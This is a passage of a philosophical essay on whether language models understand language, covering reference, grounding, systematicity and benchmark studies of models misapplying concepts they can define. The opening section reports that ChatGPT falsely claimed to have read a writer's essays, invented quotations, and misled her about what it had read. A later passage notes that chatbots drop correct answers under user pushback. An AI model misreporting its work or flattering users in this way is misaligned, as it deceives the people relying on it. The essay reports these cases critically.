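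In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) discuss an exchange that shows what this involves. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. She asked how it would know which were best, and it replied that it would read them as an editor or agent would. She sent links to the essays, and it praised them. When she became suspicious and asked whether it was really reading them, it insisted that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines it claimed to have liked, none of which she had written. It then admitted that it had been unable to open one of the essays, but falsely implied that it had read others.

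Suppose a human editor had behaved like this. By saying he had read the essays, he would have committed himself to being able to say what was in them. The invented quotations would have shown that he wasn't entitled to his praise. Guinzburg could have demanded an explanation, stopped trusting him and warned other writers, and he would have lost something as a result. ChatGPT did produce the words "I owe you a full, honest response", but it is hard to see what it owed or what would have happened to it if it had failed to give one. Guinzburg had to keep track of all the commitments and entitlements herself. If she had complained to OpenAI, the company would have had to answer for the mistake.

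Fenoglio thinks every exchange with a language model is one-sided in three ways. Only people enforce the standards of correctness, only people bear responsibility, and what the system produces counts as a move in the conversation only if people take it up. He says this doesn't depend on how capable the system is, because a better model would be more persuasive but no more accountable.

He seems to be right about who is accountable at present, but his conclusion that a language model can't understand is harder to accept. By his own account no behaviour could pass his test, since the test is whether the system has a certain position among people who hold one another to account. Understanding a word looks more like an ability. Parents do hold a four-year-old to account when they remind her that she said she would tidy up, but they can do so only because she already understands roughly what she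 said and what they are reproaching her for. Her position among speakers depends partly on what she understands, so her understanding can't consist only in having that position.

Answerability matters more for some things people do with words than for others. Someone can't make a promise if nobody can hold them to anything, because a promise gives another person a claim on whoever makes it. But understanding what a promise is doesn't require making one. A judge can tell whether two strangers made a binding agreement without being a party to it. If ChatGPT can't promise, it might still understand the word "promise", although it would be an unusual speaker. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could put AI systems in a position to make commitments.

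### What words inherit

A modest claim in favour of language models is that the words they produce have their usual meanings, whatever the models themselves are like. Millière and Buckner report an argument for this by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who rely on Kripke's account of names. According to Kripke, a name refers to someone through a chain of uses that goes back to when he was first given the name. A speaker needs to know very little about him. Someone who has heard of Feynman in conversation, and knows only that he was a physicist, can still ask when Feynman died. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words can refer in the same way if the model counts as part of the community that passes the words on.

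This proviso matters because Kripke also required the speaker to intend to use the name as the people she learned it from did. If I call my cat Napoleon, I am not talking about the emperor. It is unclear whether a language model can have such an intention. Steffen Koch thinks it doesn't need to, because its design makes it continue past usage, which is what the intention was meant to ensure. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and allows that mechanical repetition can pass on a reference.

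Stone and Stojnić reach a similar conclusion without revising the theory of language. They call meaning "a low bar". On their view, if Claude answers a question with the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true, and we don't have to suppose that Claude has a mind. They add that we couldn't criticise chatbots if their sentences had no meaning. ChatGPT's statements to Guinzburg were false only because the sentences had their ordinary meanings.

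That argument convincingly explains where a model's words get their meaning, but it doesn't show what the model has mastered. A photocopy of a letter about Madrid is also about Madrid, yet nobody credits the photocopier with understanding.

The comparison with a photocopier has limits, though. According to Millière and Buckner, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald noticed that models seem able to introduce new names, for example for part of a picture they have made out of typed characters. Nobody has used the name before, so the model can't have inherited the name's reference. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that if a model's behaviour is best explained by attributing beliefs and intentions to it, then it has them, including the intention to name something. We have never had reason to explain a photocopier's behaviour this way.

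### Flexible use and degrees of grounding

Philosophers who credit models with more than meaningful output have to say what the models can do. *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks* proposes flexibility as the mark of understanding. Someone who understands a text can summarise it, translate it and answer questions about it, as well as repeat it from memory. A machine would have to adapt by itself to new material and new tasks, and do them about as well as people. The paper, dated December 2022, concludes that no system yet understood language but that some had come surprisingly close. The best models already outscored people on collections of language tests, but the paper warns that such scores don't show equal skill in everyday conversation.

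Chatbots now routinely move between translation, sums and jokes in a single conversation, so by this standard the case that they understand is stronger than it was in 2022. The standard also fits what Wittgenstein says about the pupil who continues a series, because in both cases we judge understanding by what someone goes on to do. But the paper concedes that most Wittgenstein scholars may require more than this, because they think understanding involves norms that in practice apply only to human beings. This is close to Fenoglio's view.

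Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, thinks that grounding comes in degrees and in three kinds:

* *Functional* grounding is a matter of the roles that expressions play within a system. The bishop in chess is whatever piece moves and captures diagonally, and MuZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, picked up that role without ever seeing a wooden bishop. Similarly, anyone who says that ants are insects has tacitly said that they are animals.
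* *Social* grounding is a matter of how far a system takes part in a community's language-games. Lyre thinks that models acquire it as people find them useful and include them in what they do with words. He compares the best ones to young children.
* *Causal* grounding is contact with the things words are about. A text-only model has it only indirectly, through the people who saw and handled those things and then wrote about them.

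Lyre concludes that models have a reasonable amount of the first, a little of the second and some indirect form of the third, and so understand language in an elementary way. This fits how people gradually gain and lose mastery of a concept.

Lyre's account of social grounding is the least convincing part of his argument. A dictionary is very useful, and we routinely use one to settle arguments about words, but it doesn't take part in those arguments. A child is different because she and other speakers act on each other. She interrupts them, refuses to believe them and corrects their mistakes. Chatbots do some of this, which is better evidence that they take part in a language than their usefulness is. Lyre and Fenoglio both emphasise that people take up what models produce, but Lyre thinks this draws the models into our language-games, while Fenoglio thinks it shows that only people are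 playing.

### From one ability to the rest

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) use holism to argue that language models have mental abilities, though holism can also count against that claim. If mental abilities are connected, finding one is a reason to expect the others. They start from what they consider a simple observation, that ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them, as when it answers "Paris" to someone who asks for the capital of France. They then add a series of links from this observation to nearly everything else we associate with a mind. Here are five of the links, each with a case that raises some doubt about it.

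| If something … | then it … | A case to try |
|---|---|---|
| understands questions in English | knows what the English words mean | A dog runs to the door when it hears "Do you want a walk?" |
| reliably answers varied questions on a topic | knows things about the topic | A calculator gets every sum right |
| knows something | believes it | GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son |
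| answers questions | performs actions | A speaking clock tells callers the time |
| performs actions | has intentions | A chess program gives up a bishop to win a rook |

Cappelen and Dever follow further links to goals and reasoning, and conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", though they leave consciousness out of the discussion. They claim only that each step is reasonable, not that it would be impossible to have one of these abilities without the next. For example, when we see someone act, we have strong evidence that she intended something, and we would need strong evidence to change our minds.

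Calculators and clocks are a problem for Cappelen and Dever. If these devices answer questions in the ordinary sense, the links imply that a speaking clock has intentions. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a clock doesn't really answer anyone because it understands nothing. But then we couldn't simply observe that ChatGPT answers questions, because we would first have to know that it understands them. They would do better to point to the variety of things ChatGPT can do. A clock only tells the time, whereas ChatGPT can plan a weekend in Paris, give reasons for the plan and revise it for someone who hates museums. Cappelen and Dever do think that the parts of their account reinforce one another, so the links should be more reliable where many of the abilities are present together.

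Still, links that hold for people may not hold for other systems. Cappelen and Dever imagine ChatGPT attributing *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell. A user says that Gareth Evans wrote it, and ChatGPT acknowledges the mistake, thanks him and updates its answer. In a person, this would be good evidence of a change of mind. But Stone and Stojnić cite research which found that chatbots also frequently abandon correct answers when users challenge them. If ChatGPT would have thanked the user just as warmly for saying that Bertrand Russell wrote the book, its thanks are poor evidence that it has changed its mind. We can test this by giving it false corrections as well as true ones. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on documents about cakes kept to its oven temperature when challenged, so a model may pass the test on some subjects and fail it on others.

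Cappelen and Dever warn against concluding that a system has no mind because it performs oddly, and they point out that children give irrelevant answers and make things up all the time. That is fair, but the false corrections are a problem because, in a chatbot, a familiar sign of belief may not accompany belief, not because the model makes mistakes.

Someone who is sure that ChatGPT has no intentions can follow the same links in reverse and conclude that it performs no actions, and therefore never answers a question. Cappelen and Dever prefer to reason from its answers to its intentions because they are surer that it answers questions than they are of any theory of intention. People who have used a chatbot for years may agree with them, though people who have just read about Guinzburg's essays may not.

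### When the system can look, act and remember

Many of the systems in use in 2026 take in images, run programs, and keep notes from one conversation to the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses how these additions bear, in theory, on questions about understanding, and reports that there is little evidence so far. The additions affect some of the arguments much more than others.

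Visual input affects the octopus argument most. If the octopus has a camera on the beach, it can compare the signal for "bear" with the appearance of bears, so the third step of the argument, that it receives only expressions, is no longer true. Durt would object that even a video reaches a model as symbols, which the model relates only to other symbols. But what we see reaches our brains as nerve impulses, so the form in which information arrives can't be the whole problem. It may matter more whether the system can act on what it sees.

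Lyre illustrates these stages with Papageno, who grows up in a bare room with books, newspapers, a radio and a telephone, but no pictures. This is roughly the position of a text-only model. Papageno then gets pictures, later sees the world directly, and finally moves about in it. An agent that clicks a button and sees the page change has reached something like the last stage, though it acts only inside a computer.

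Language agents, systems built around a language model so that they can plan and act, rely less on other people's earlier use of a name to refer to something. If an agent creates a file, names it "budget-2" and opens it again the next day, its own history connects it with that file, and the name doesn't depend on anyone's earlier use. It is also easier to accept that a system's answers are linked to action when it has booked a train as well as described one. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a wide range of theories of belief and desire imply that language agents can have both. One exception is the view that beliefs must have the kind of inner workings they have in humans.

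Memory slightly weakens the objection that a chatbot lacks a life. A chatbot without memory begins each conversation like the woman in Cockburn's example, who spoke as if she had never discussed John. If a chatbot remembers what its user said about John and takes it into account the next week, we have less reason to doubt that it was taking part in a conversation. The objection still applies in part, because the chatbot has never been anxious in a pandemic.

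Answerability changes least. Fenoglio says that an output no human reads has no communicative standing, which now seems too strict. If an agent orders shoes from a shop's ordering program, the order counts and the shoes arrive, although nobody has read it. People also aren't the only source of correction, since an agent whose program crashes may rewrite it without being told to. Fenoglio could reply that people decided what the program was for. He would certainly be right that the agent's owner has to pay for the shoes and return them if they don't fit.

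### Checkmate, red and pain

How much a text-only system misses depends on the word. "Checkmate" is used almost entirely in words and symbols. A player gives checkmate when she attacks the king and her opponent has no legal way to end the attack. People can play by post, writing down their moves and never touching a piece. If White plays f3 and then g4, and Black replies with e5 and then Qh4, White is checkmated. A system that finds Black's last move, calls it mate and explains why the king can't escape has done everything that a correspondence player does with the word. Lyre notes that, for Wittgenstein, playing a game is a shared social practice, so one may doubt that the system is *playing*, but a person can know what checkmate is without ever having played chess.

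More of the use of "red" lies outside words, though text contains traces of how colours look as well as statements about red things. Lyre cites work by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021), who found that the structure of human colour perception (roughly, which colours look more alike than others) can be recovered from models trained only on text. Such a model may place orange between yellow and red, but it can't use colour to pick out the ripest strawberry in a bowl.

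Like a text-only model, someone blind from birth can't pick out a strawberry by its colour, but we don't usually say that she has no concept of red. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues (2021) found that blind and sighted adults reasoned similarly about which kinds of thing tend to share a colour, although the blind adults agreed less about the colours of particular things. So a person can learn a good deal about colour without seeing any. But this gives only limited support to the idea that a text-only model could have the concept of red, because a blind woman learns her colour words while having other contact with coloured things. She can hold the strawberry, ask a friend whether it is ripe and choose a red dress for a party.

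Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025), writing in *Nature Human Behaviour*, looked for this kind of difference by comparing people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by several language models. The ratings covered matters such as how pleasant a thing is, how much people experience it through a sense such as smell, and how much they experience it by moving a part of the body such as the hand or foot. Models and people agreed most on matters such as pleasantness, less on the senses and least on movement. Models that had also learned from images agreed better with people on features connected with sight, which is roughly what we should expect if text alone leaves gaps and pictures fill some of them. But rating a word is only one rather unusual way to use it, and someone who misjudges how much the feet have to do with "ladder" may still know what a ladder is.

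"Pain" is harder, partly because people confuse mastering the concept with being in pain. A newborn can be in pain without having the concept. A few people are born unable to feel pain, and one of them could become a good nurse. She would ask patients where it hurts, tell a dull ache from a stabbing pain by their descriptions, and give them pain relief. She would have mastered most of the concept without ever having felt pain. So even if a language model feels nothing, it doesn't follow that it lacks the concept of pain.

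Much of the nurse's skill isn't verbal, however. She stops pressing on a stomach when the patient winces, and she notices when someone says "I'm fine" through clenched teeth. A text-only model can describe such reactions but can't respond to a wince that nobody has put into words, though a system with a camera might. People also talk about their own pain. In section 244 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein suggests that a child learns to say that something hurts in place of crying. The nurse never learned to do this, but she knows that "I have a headache" would be false if she said it, so she doesn't say it. If a model that feels nothing outputs "I have a headache" because people who write about late nights often complain of one, it has made a mistake about pain that the nurse wouldn't make.

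## Testing one concept across many uses

A person or a model may be able to use a word in some ways but not others. A nurse who has never felt pain can use the word "pain" in nearly every way except to report her own, and a text-only model can describe a ripe strawberry but can't pick one out of a bowl. Nobody can test every use of a word, and success with only one may be luck, so anyone testing for mastery has to choose which uses to test and how many.

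### Wet cups and red balls

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition on having thoughts, the Generality Constraint. If someone can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G, she must also be able to think that *a* is G. A child who can think that the cup is red and that the ball is wet must therefore be able to think that the cup is wet. If she couldn't, it would be hard to say that she had separate ideas of the cup and of its colour. She might have only one response to red cups and another to wet balls.

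The constraint requires the child to be able to use the concepts she already has in a range of thoughts, not to master a whole language. If she can think about *m* things and has concepts of *n* properties, she should be able to think *m* × *n* simple thoughts. With two things and two properties, that is only four. So the constraint supports at most the minimum claim, that every concept requires some others, no matter which, and it gives no reason to think that having the concept "red" requires having the concept "money".

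Even the range may be narrower than the multiplication suggests. Someone who can think that her brother is late and that seven is prime may not be able to make sense of the thought that her brother is prime. Evans allowed an exception for combinations that mix categories like this. *The Generality of Particular Thought* objects to two arguments for a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one, on which a thinker must be able to recombine her concepts over "some reasonable range".

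Computer scientists test for a similar property in language, which they call systematicity. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn introduced the term in 1988, in a paper arguing against neural networks as models of the mind. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) gives the example of someone who understands "brown cat" because they understand "brown dog" and "black cat". Systematicity comes in degrees. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025), following work by Hadley, defines a system as weakly systematic if it needs to have seen each word in every position the grammar allows. A strongly systematic system can also handle a familiar word in a new position, such as "dog" as the object of a verb after seeing it only as a subject.

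Language models have a mixed record on such tests. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) describes one in which models had to write a sentence containing four familiar concepts. They usually included all four, but did much worse when they also had to put them in a given order. In another, models struggled to build new Turkish and Finnish words from familiar parts, especially longer words. But we shouldn't expect perfect scores, because language isn't perfectly systematic. For example, a guinea pig is not a pig from Guinea. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* (2023) calls natural language "at most quasi-compositional" and concludes that uneven generalisation doesn't show that a model has missed anything important about language.

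Evans's constraint is also hard to apply to a language model. The model can easily produce "The cup is wet", or almost any other combination of words, but the constraint is about thoughts. Sainsbury (2025) explains in *“Adequate Ideas” and Proper Names* that Evans held that it is easy to become able to refer to someone by name but demanding to think about the person. So we need to use questions with right and wrong answers to check whether a model uses combinations of words correctly, not just whether it can combine them freely.

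### An exam about haiku

An exam covers only a tiny part of what a student should have learned, yet we usually trust the result. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why that trust is reasonable with people but may not be with language models.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" starts with the set of all texts relevant to a concept. For "haiku", these include every poem that might be one. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that assigns 1 to each text that is a valid use of the concept and 0 to each that isn't. One interpretation, *f\**, is correct. People who misunderstand a concept have a different interpretation, but they tend to go wrong in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's three lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will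 make the same mistake in every haiku she writes.

A keystone is a set of questions, none of them unnecessary, such that any human who answers them all correctly understands the concept. Formally, if *f\** is the correct interpretation, a keystone is a minimal set *S* such that, for any interpretation *f* that a human might have, if *f*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f\**.

Suppose people misunderstand "haiku" in only three ways. Some think the pattern is 5–8–5, some think any three lines make a haiku, and some have the right pattern but think the poem must also rhyme. The last column gives an imaginary language model's answers.

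| Poem | Correct | "5–8–5" | "Any three lines" | "Must rhyme" | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5–7–5, unrhymed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: 5–8–5, unrhymed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: 5–7–5, rhymed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D: 4–6–4, unrhymed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who accepts any three lines would still judge poem A correctly, and someone who insists on rhyme would still judge poem B correctly, so neither poem is enough on its own. But only someone with the correct interpretation accepts A and rejects B, so the two together are a keystone. If the candidate is human, an examiner needs to ask only these two questions.

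The model also accepts A and rejects B, but then it accepts D. Mancoridis and colleagues call a wrong answer like this a potemkin, after the sham Potemkin villages. A and D also form a keystone, since no human with a mistaken interpretation accepts A and rejects D. The two exams test people equally well, but the model passes the one with A and B and fails the one with A and D.

According to Mancoridis and colleagues, keystones are a valid test for models if models can interpret a concept in the same ways as people. A slightly weaker condition would be enough, namely that every mistaken interpretation a model might have is also one a human might have. But we have no general reason to expect even this. Teachers know from long experience what mistakes children make, which is why so few of them need to worry about the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000. We have much less experience with language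 models, and some of it is out of date as soon as a new model appears.

The framework suits some concepts better than others. It treats a concept as a set of rules that gives every text a right answer, which is close to Wittgenstein's abandoned view of language as a calculus. Many concepts in game theory fit this description. "Haiku" fits it less clearly, because many poets who write haiku in English ignore the syllable count. It would be hard to specify *f\** for "hope".

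### Defining a word and then using it

In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a short poem in which the first line ended in "out" and the third line was missing its last word. GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

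To see how common such failures were, they tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary, nine came from game theory, and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy of continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. They used a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, and then had to use them in three ways:

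* *Classification.* The model had to say whether something was an example of the concept. For the biases, it read posts by Reddit users who wondered whether they were overreacting, and the right answer was the majority verdict of three psychologists.
* *Generation.* The model had to write an example that met further conditions. It might have to write an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity".
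* *Editing.* The model had to change something so that it became an example or stopped being one, for instance by supplying the missing part of a haiku.

After defining a concept correctly, the models failed about 40 per cent of the time at generation and about 40 per cent of the time at editing. The reported rate for classification is 0.55, but this number is on a different scale. Since anyone can get half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that 1 means no better than chance. The models were therefore wrong about 27 per cent of the time. (In the conference text, Mancoridis and colleagues print 0.44 as the overall rate for classification. This must be a mistake if it is an average, because the seven models' own rates range from 0.47 to 0.66, with a mean of about 0.55.)

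One objection is that people can also define things they can't apply. Students memorise definitions before exams, and one who can recite a definition of "inflation" may be unable to say whether prices are rising. If that is common, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and defining a concept correctly and then misapplying it isn't peculiar to models.

Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this. In a further analysis, they required a correct definition and several correct classifications, then checked whether the model could answer ten more questions correctly. The stricter entry requirement improved the results only modestly. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard. A candidate with a 90 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, will get all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time.

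Giving people the same tasks would have helped. The researchers offer examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, and the poem about "out" and "soft" is a convincing one, but others are less clear. In the generation task for biases, the model had to show two biases while avoiding a third, which many people who know all three might find difficult. A model could also write a good analogy and fail because it left out the dialogue. Each model produced only one example per concept, so its score for generation depends on about thirty answers.

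So the study gives good evidence that these models' definitions of a word were a poor guide to how they otherwise used it. Similarly, when a model's belief had been edited, its direct answer was a poor guide to what else it would say. The study gives weaker evidence that the models misunderstood concepts in ways no human would.

### When a model marks its own work

The person who thinks haiku have a 5–8–5 pattern is wrong but consistent, because she will write poems with this pattern and later judge them to be haiku. A model that fails these tests might be consistently wrong too, or it might have no settled interpretation of the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by asking a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking it in a separate conversation whether what it had written was an example.

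They also tried a more general test. For each exam question that a model could answer, they had it write five new questions about the same concept, answer them and grade its own answers. They also had it write a slightly wrong answer to each new question and grade that, in case it marked every answer correct.

Neither test needs an outside judge, because two contradictory verdicts can't both be right. If a man calls a poem a haiku on Monday and denies it on Tuesday, he was wrong on one of those days, even if we don't know which. If he gives the same answer on both days, he could still be wrong both times, so Mancoridis and colleagues treat the second test's result as a lower bound on how often a model misunderstands. The scores below are doubled error rates, so 0 means complete agreement and 1 means chance-level agreement.

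| Model | Disagreement about its own examples | Disagreement when grading its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| All nine models tested | 0.22 | 0.62 |

The two columns put the models in nearly opposite orders. If both tests measured only how settled a model's concepts were, we would expect the same models to do badly on both, so at least one must also be measuring something else. The second test may partly measure how well a model can make an answer slightly wrong. If a model tries to write a wrong answer, accidentally writes a right one and then marks it as right, the test counts that as a failure to understand. An ambiguous question could also produce disagreement in a model that understands the concept.

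Some of the models often contradicted themselves; GPT-4o did so on roughly a third of its own examples. In such cases, the phrase "the model's interpretation *f*" is misleading because the model gives the same text different values on different occasions. Developers have since replaced all these models, and the low scores for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason before answering, suggest that such contradictions aren't inevitable.

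### One rule, five uses

A model can learn the definition of a haiku from an encyclopaedia, but not the definition of a rule that has no name. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, used rules of this kind from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles by the researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every row of the input has one grey cell, and its position determines the colour of the whole row in the output. With colours chosen for illustration, a pair might look like this:

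```
Input      Output
. . #      G G G
. # .      Y Y Y
# . .      R R R
```

The standard test requires only the output for a new input. Beger and colleagues also tested five other uses of the same rule.

| Use | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program that turns any such input into the right output |
| Classification | Judge whether each of five pairs follows the rule, with no mistakes |
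| Generation | Make up a new pair that follows it |
| Editing | Repair a faulty pair, such as one with a green row that should be yellow |
| Inversion | Work out an input from its output |

They tested five models on 400 of the original puzzles, twice each. All the scores below are percentages.

| Model | Standard test | All five other uses | If the uses were independent | Weakest single use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
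| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 34.0 | 73.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 20.1 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 30.2 | 66.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 8.1 | 42.4 |

The models lost between 25 and 52 points when they had to succeed at all five uses. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest standard score but did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the full set.

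Much of this loss comes from multiplying the success rates. If a model succeeds at each of the five uses on 80 per cent of the puzzles, and its successes are independent, it will succeed at all five on 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, of them. Beger and colleagues call the product of a model's five scores the independence baseline. For Claude Opus 4.6 it is 0.668 × 0.715 × 0.789 × 0.882 × 0.910, or about 30 per cent.

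At the other extreme, a model that either had a rule or lacked it, and made no mistakes with the rules it had, would get the same score on every use and on the full set. A model's score on the full set can't be higher than its score on its weakest use. The real scores lie between the independence baseline and this upper limit. Gemini's is about halfway, and the others are closer to the baseline. Scores above the baseline don't necessarily show that the five uses depend on a single grasp of the rule, because some puzzles are easier than others, and a model will tend to do better on every use with the easy ones.

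Beger and colleagues also tried to distinguish an inability to use a rule in a particular way from ordinary unreliability. They retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had succeeded at all five uses. Testing each of the five uses once exposed at least one failure 25.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 20.2 per cent when a single use was tested five times. The difference is probably real, which supports testing different uses, but it is small. Most of the failures that the varied test found on these puzzles could therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being inconsistent between attempts. In the main experiment, it succeeded fully on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 puzzles were common to both.

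Some models wrote a correct program for a rule but then misapplied the rule themselves. Beger and colleagues emphasise that in these cases the program agreed with the model's other answer only 21.1 per cent of the time. A low figure is to be expected, because a correct program can't often agree with a wrong answer. The frequency of these mistakes is more informative. The paper's counts imply that models which had written a correct program misjudged about 7 per cent of the pairs they had to classify, failed to produce a valid new pair about 16 per cent of the time, and failed at inversion about 10 per cent of the time. These are real lapses, but they don't suggest that the program gave only the appearance of understanding.

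The models' rate of full success fell to between 1 and 8 per cent on 50 new puzzles that the team designed for the study. But scores on the standard test also fell, to between 17 and 64 per cent, so the models often hadn't found the rule. The old puzzles have been public for years, and at least one of the five models had reportedly trained on some of them. The new ones may also be harder.

The low scores are difficult to interpret because the researchers, to save money, mostly used settings at which the models reason only briefly. But Claude Opus 4.6 had a generous limit on its reasoning, and when they turned its reasoning off, its full score on the old puzzles fell from 37.6 to 21.8 per cent. The other models might well have done better with more time to reason.

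The study also has no formal comparison with people. For each new puzzle, the team checked that at least one colleague who hadn't designed it could find the right output, but they didn't report how people do on the five uses. Many people couldn't do the first one because they can't program. But someone who sees that the grey cell determines the colour of the row has grasped the rule, even if they can't write it in Python.

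It is sometimes also unclear which rule the examples show. Another team's version of the grey-cell puzzle uses wider grids and divides each row into three regions. Its rule fits the original examples too, but hardly anyone would guess it from them. Beger and colleagues checked the models' programs on such broader versions of the puzzles, and only about 3 per cent were right. They sensibly didn't count this against the models. No established practice determines how to continue a new puzzle with grey cells, whereas the teacher who ordered her pupil to add 2 could appeal to the practice of arithmetic.

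### Consistently wrong

A model's consistency is easier to measure than its correctness, because nobody has to know the right answers. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) compares the consistency of ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 491 concepts. Each model produced something meant to have a certain property, then judged whether it did. For example, a model changed a multiple-choice question so that the right answer became "none of the above", then answered the new question. In another test, Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example of a concept and listed some of its attributes. Later it denied that the example had all of those attributes.

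The researchers adjusted the scores so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant complete agreement. The models scored 0.89 on average when they had to recognise their own examples of a concept, and 0.67 for their own non-examples. Some of this difference may come from a tendency to say yes, which the researchers acknowledge they couldn't fully separate from consistency.

They then compared these results with a collection of models' mistakes about medical cases, which doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for differences in medical knowledge. But a given model didn't make more mistakes with the concepts it used most consistently. With ten models, the pattern across models could easily have another cause, such as differences in how companies train them.

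Contradictions show that something has gone wrong with a model's use of a concept, but a model can also misuse a concept consistently. In the same way, a doctor might always forget to tell patients when to go to hospital, and see nothing missing when she rereads her notes. A test of mastery therefore needs some questions whose answers we already know.

### How wide a range is enough

No fixed number of uses is enough for every concept. A few questions about haiku are enough for a schoolchild because we know how schoolchildren go wrong. We should ask a new language model more questions, and different ones. They should test several kinds of use, since giving a correct definition turned out to be poor evidence of the other kinds, and some should repeat a kind of use the model has already managed. They should also include near misses. In the experiments with grids, the faulty pairs that models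 most often accepted as correct tended to be ones people had made by mistake, probably because people's mistakes usually come from a sensible but wrong idea of the rule.

Small changes to a familiar test are useful too, just as a teacher who suspects that a pupil has memorized the answers can change the numbers in a sum. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, studied whether language models can tell which expressions refer to the same thing, such as "Robert" and "he" in "Robert woke up before he went to school". The models did well on the standard tests but often failed after slight changes that we wouldn't expect to trouble a person.

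However many of these questions we add, they are all about one concept and its neighbours. To test "haiku", we may need "syllable", "line" and "poem", but we don't need "mortgage". The test should cover the variety of things a speaker can do with the concept, and a speaker with a small vocabulary can still do many different things with it.

Most models will fail some of the questions. If the failures are scattered, we may conclude that the model lacks the concept, has partly mastered it, or has mastered it but slipped in applying it. The first conclusion would be reasonable if a model did no better than chance whenever it had to do more than recite a definition. The models in these studies did much better than that, and even the older ones classified nearly three quarters of the examples correctly.

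Partial mastery is the better explanation when the failures have something in common. A model that recognises haiku but can't complete one has mastered part of the range, like Burge's patient, who knew a good deal about arthritis but not that it affects only joints. A slip is more likely when the model succeeds on a second attempt, does better with more time to reason, or rejects its own mistake when someone points to it. Several of the results show signs of slips, including GPT-4o's verdict on its own rhyme and the puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in one run but not the other.

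But we can't excuse every failure as a slip. We forgive a tired man who says "Tuesday" when he means "Thursday" because he rarely does it. If he did it every fourth time, we would stop relying on him for dates, however well he could explain the days of the week. Someone who often misuses a concept under ordinary conditions has mastered it less well, even if he can correct himself afterwards. A man who often confuses the two days still has the concept of Thursday, and models that slip in this way may have the concepts too. He only needs to check what he has said, whereas someone who thinks that a haiku has a 5–8–5 pattern needs to learn something about haiku.

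## Whether looking inside a model can settle the matter

When a model defines a haiku correctly but then fails to finish one, asking it more questions can help us tell whether it made a slip or hasn't fully mastered the concept. A teacher can do little more than ask a pupil such questions. But anyone with a copy of a language model can inspect all the numbers inside it, so perhaps researchers could use them to find out whether the model has mastered the concept.

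### A machine with every answer ready

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds conversations by looking them up. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one side's remarks all make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the person replies, it matches all three sentences in the same way to choose the fourth. If the programmers listed the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give, the machine would talk as sensibly as she does, whatever anyone typed. But Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that the credit for any clever pun it made would belong to the programmer who thought of it.

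Block concludes that the capacity to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, which also depends on what produces the responses. He claims only that at least one kind of process, looking up stored replies, rules intelligence out. He allows that Martians might process information quite differently from us and be just as intelligent.

Someone may object that Block is giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning, since we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do. He replies with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. When we find this out, we stop thinking he is a genius, but we haven't changed what we mean by "genius".

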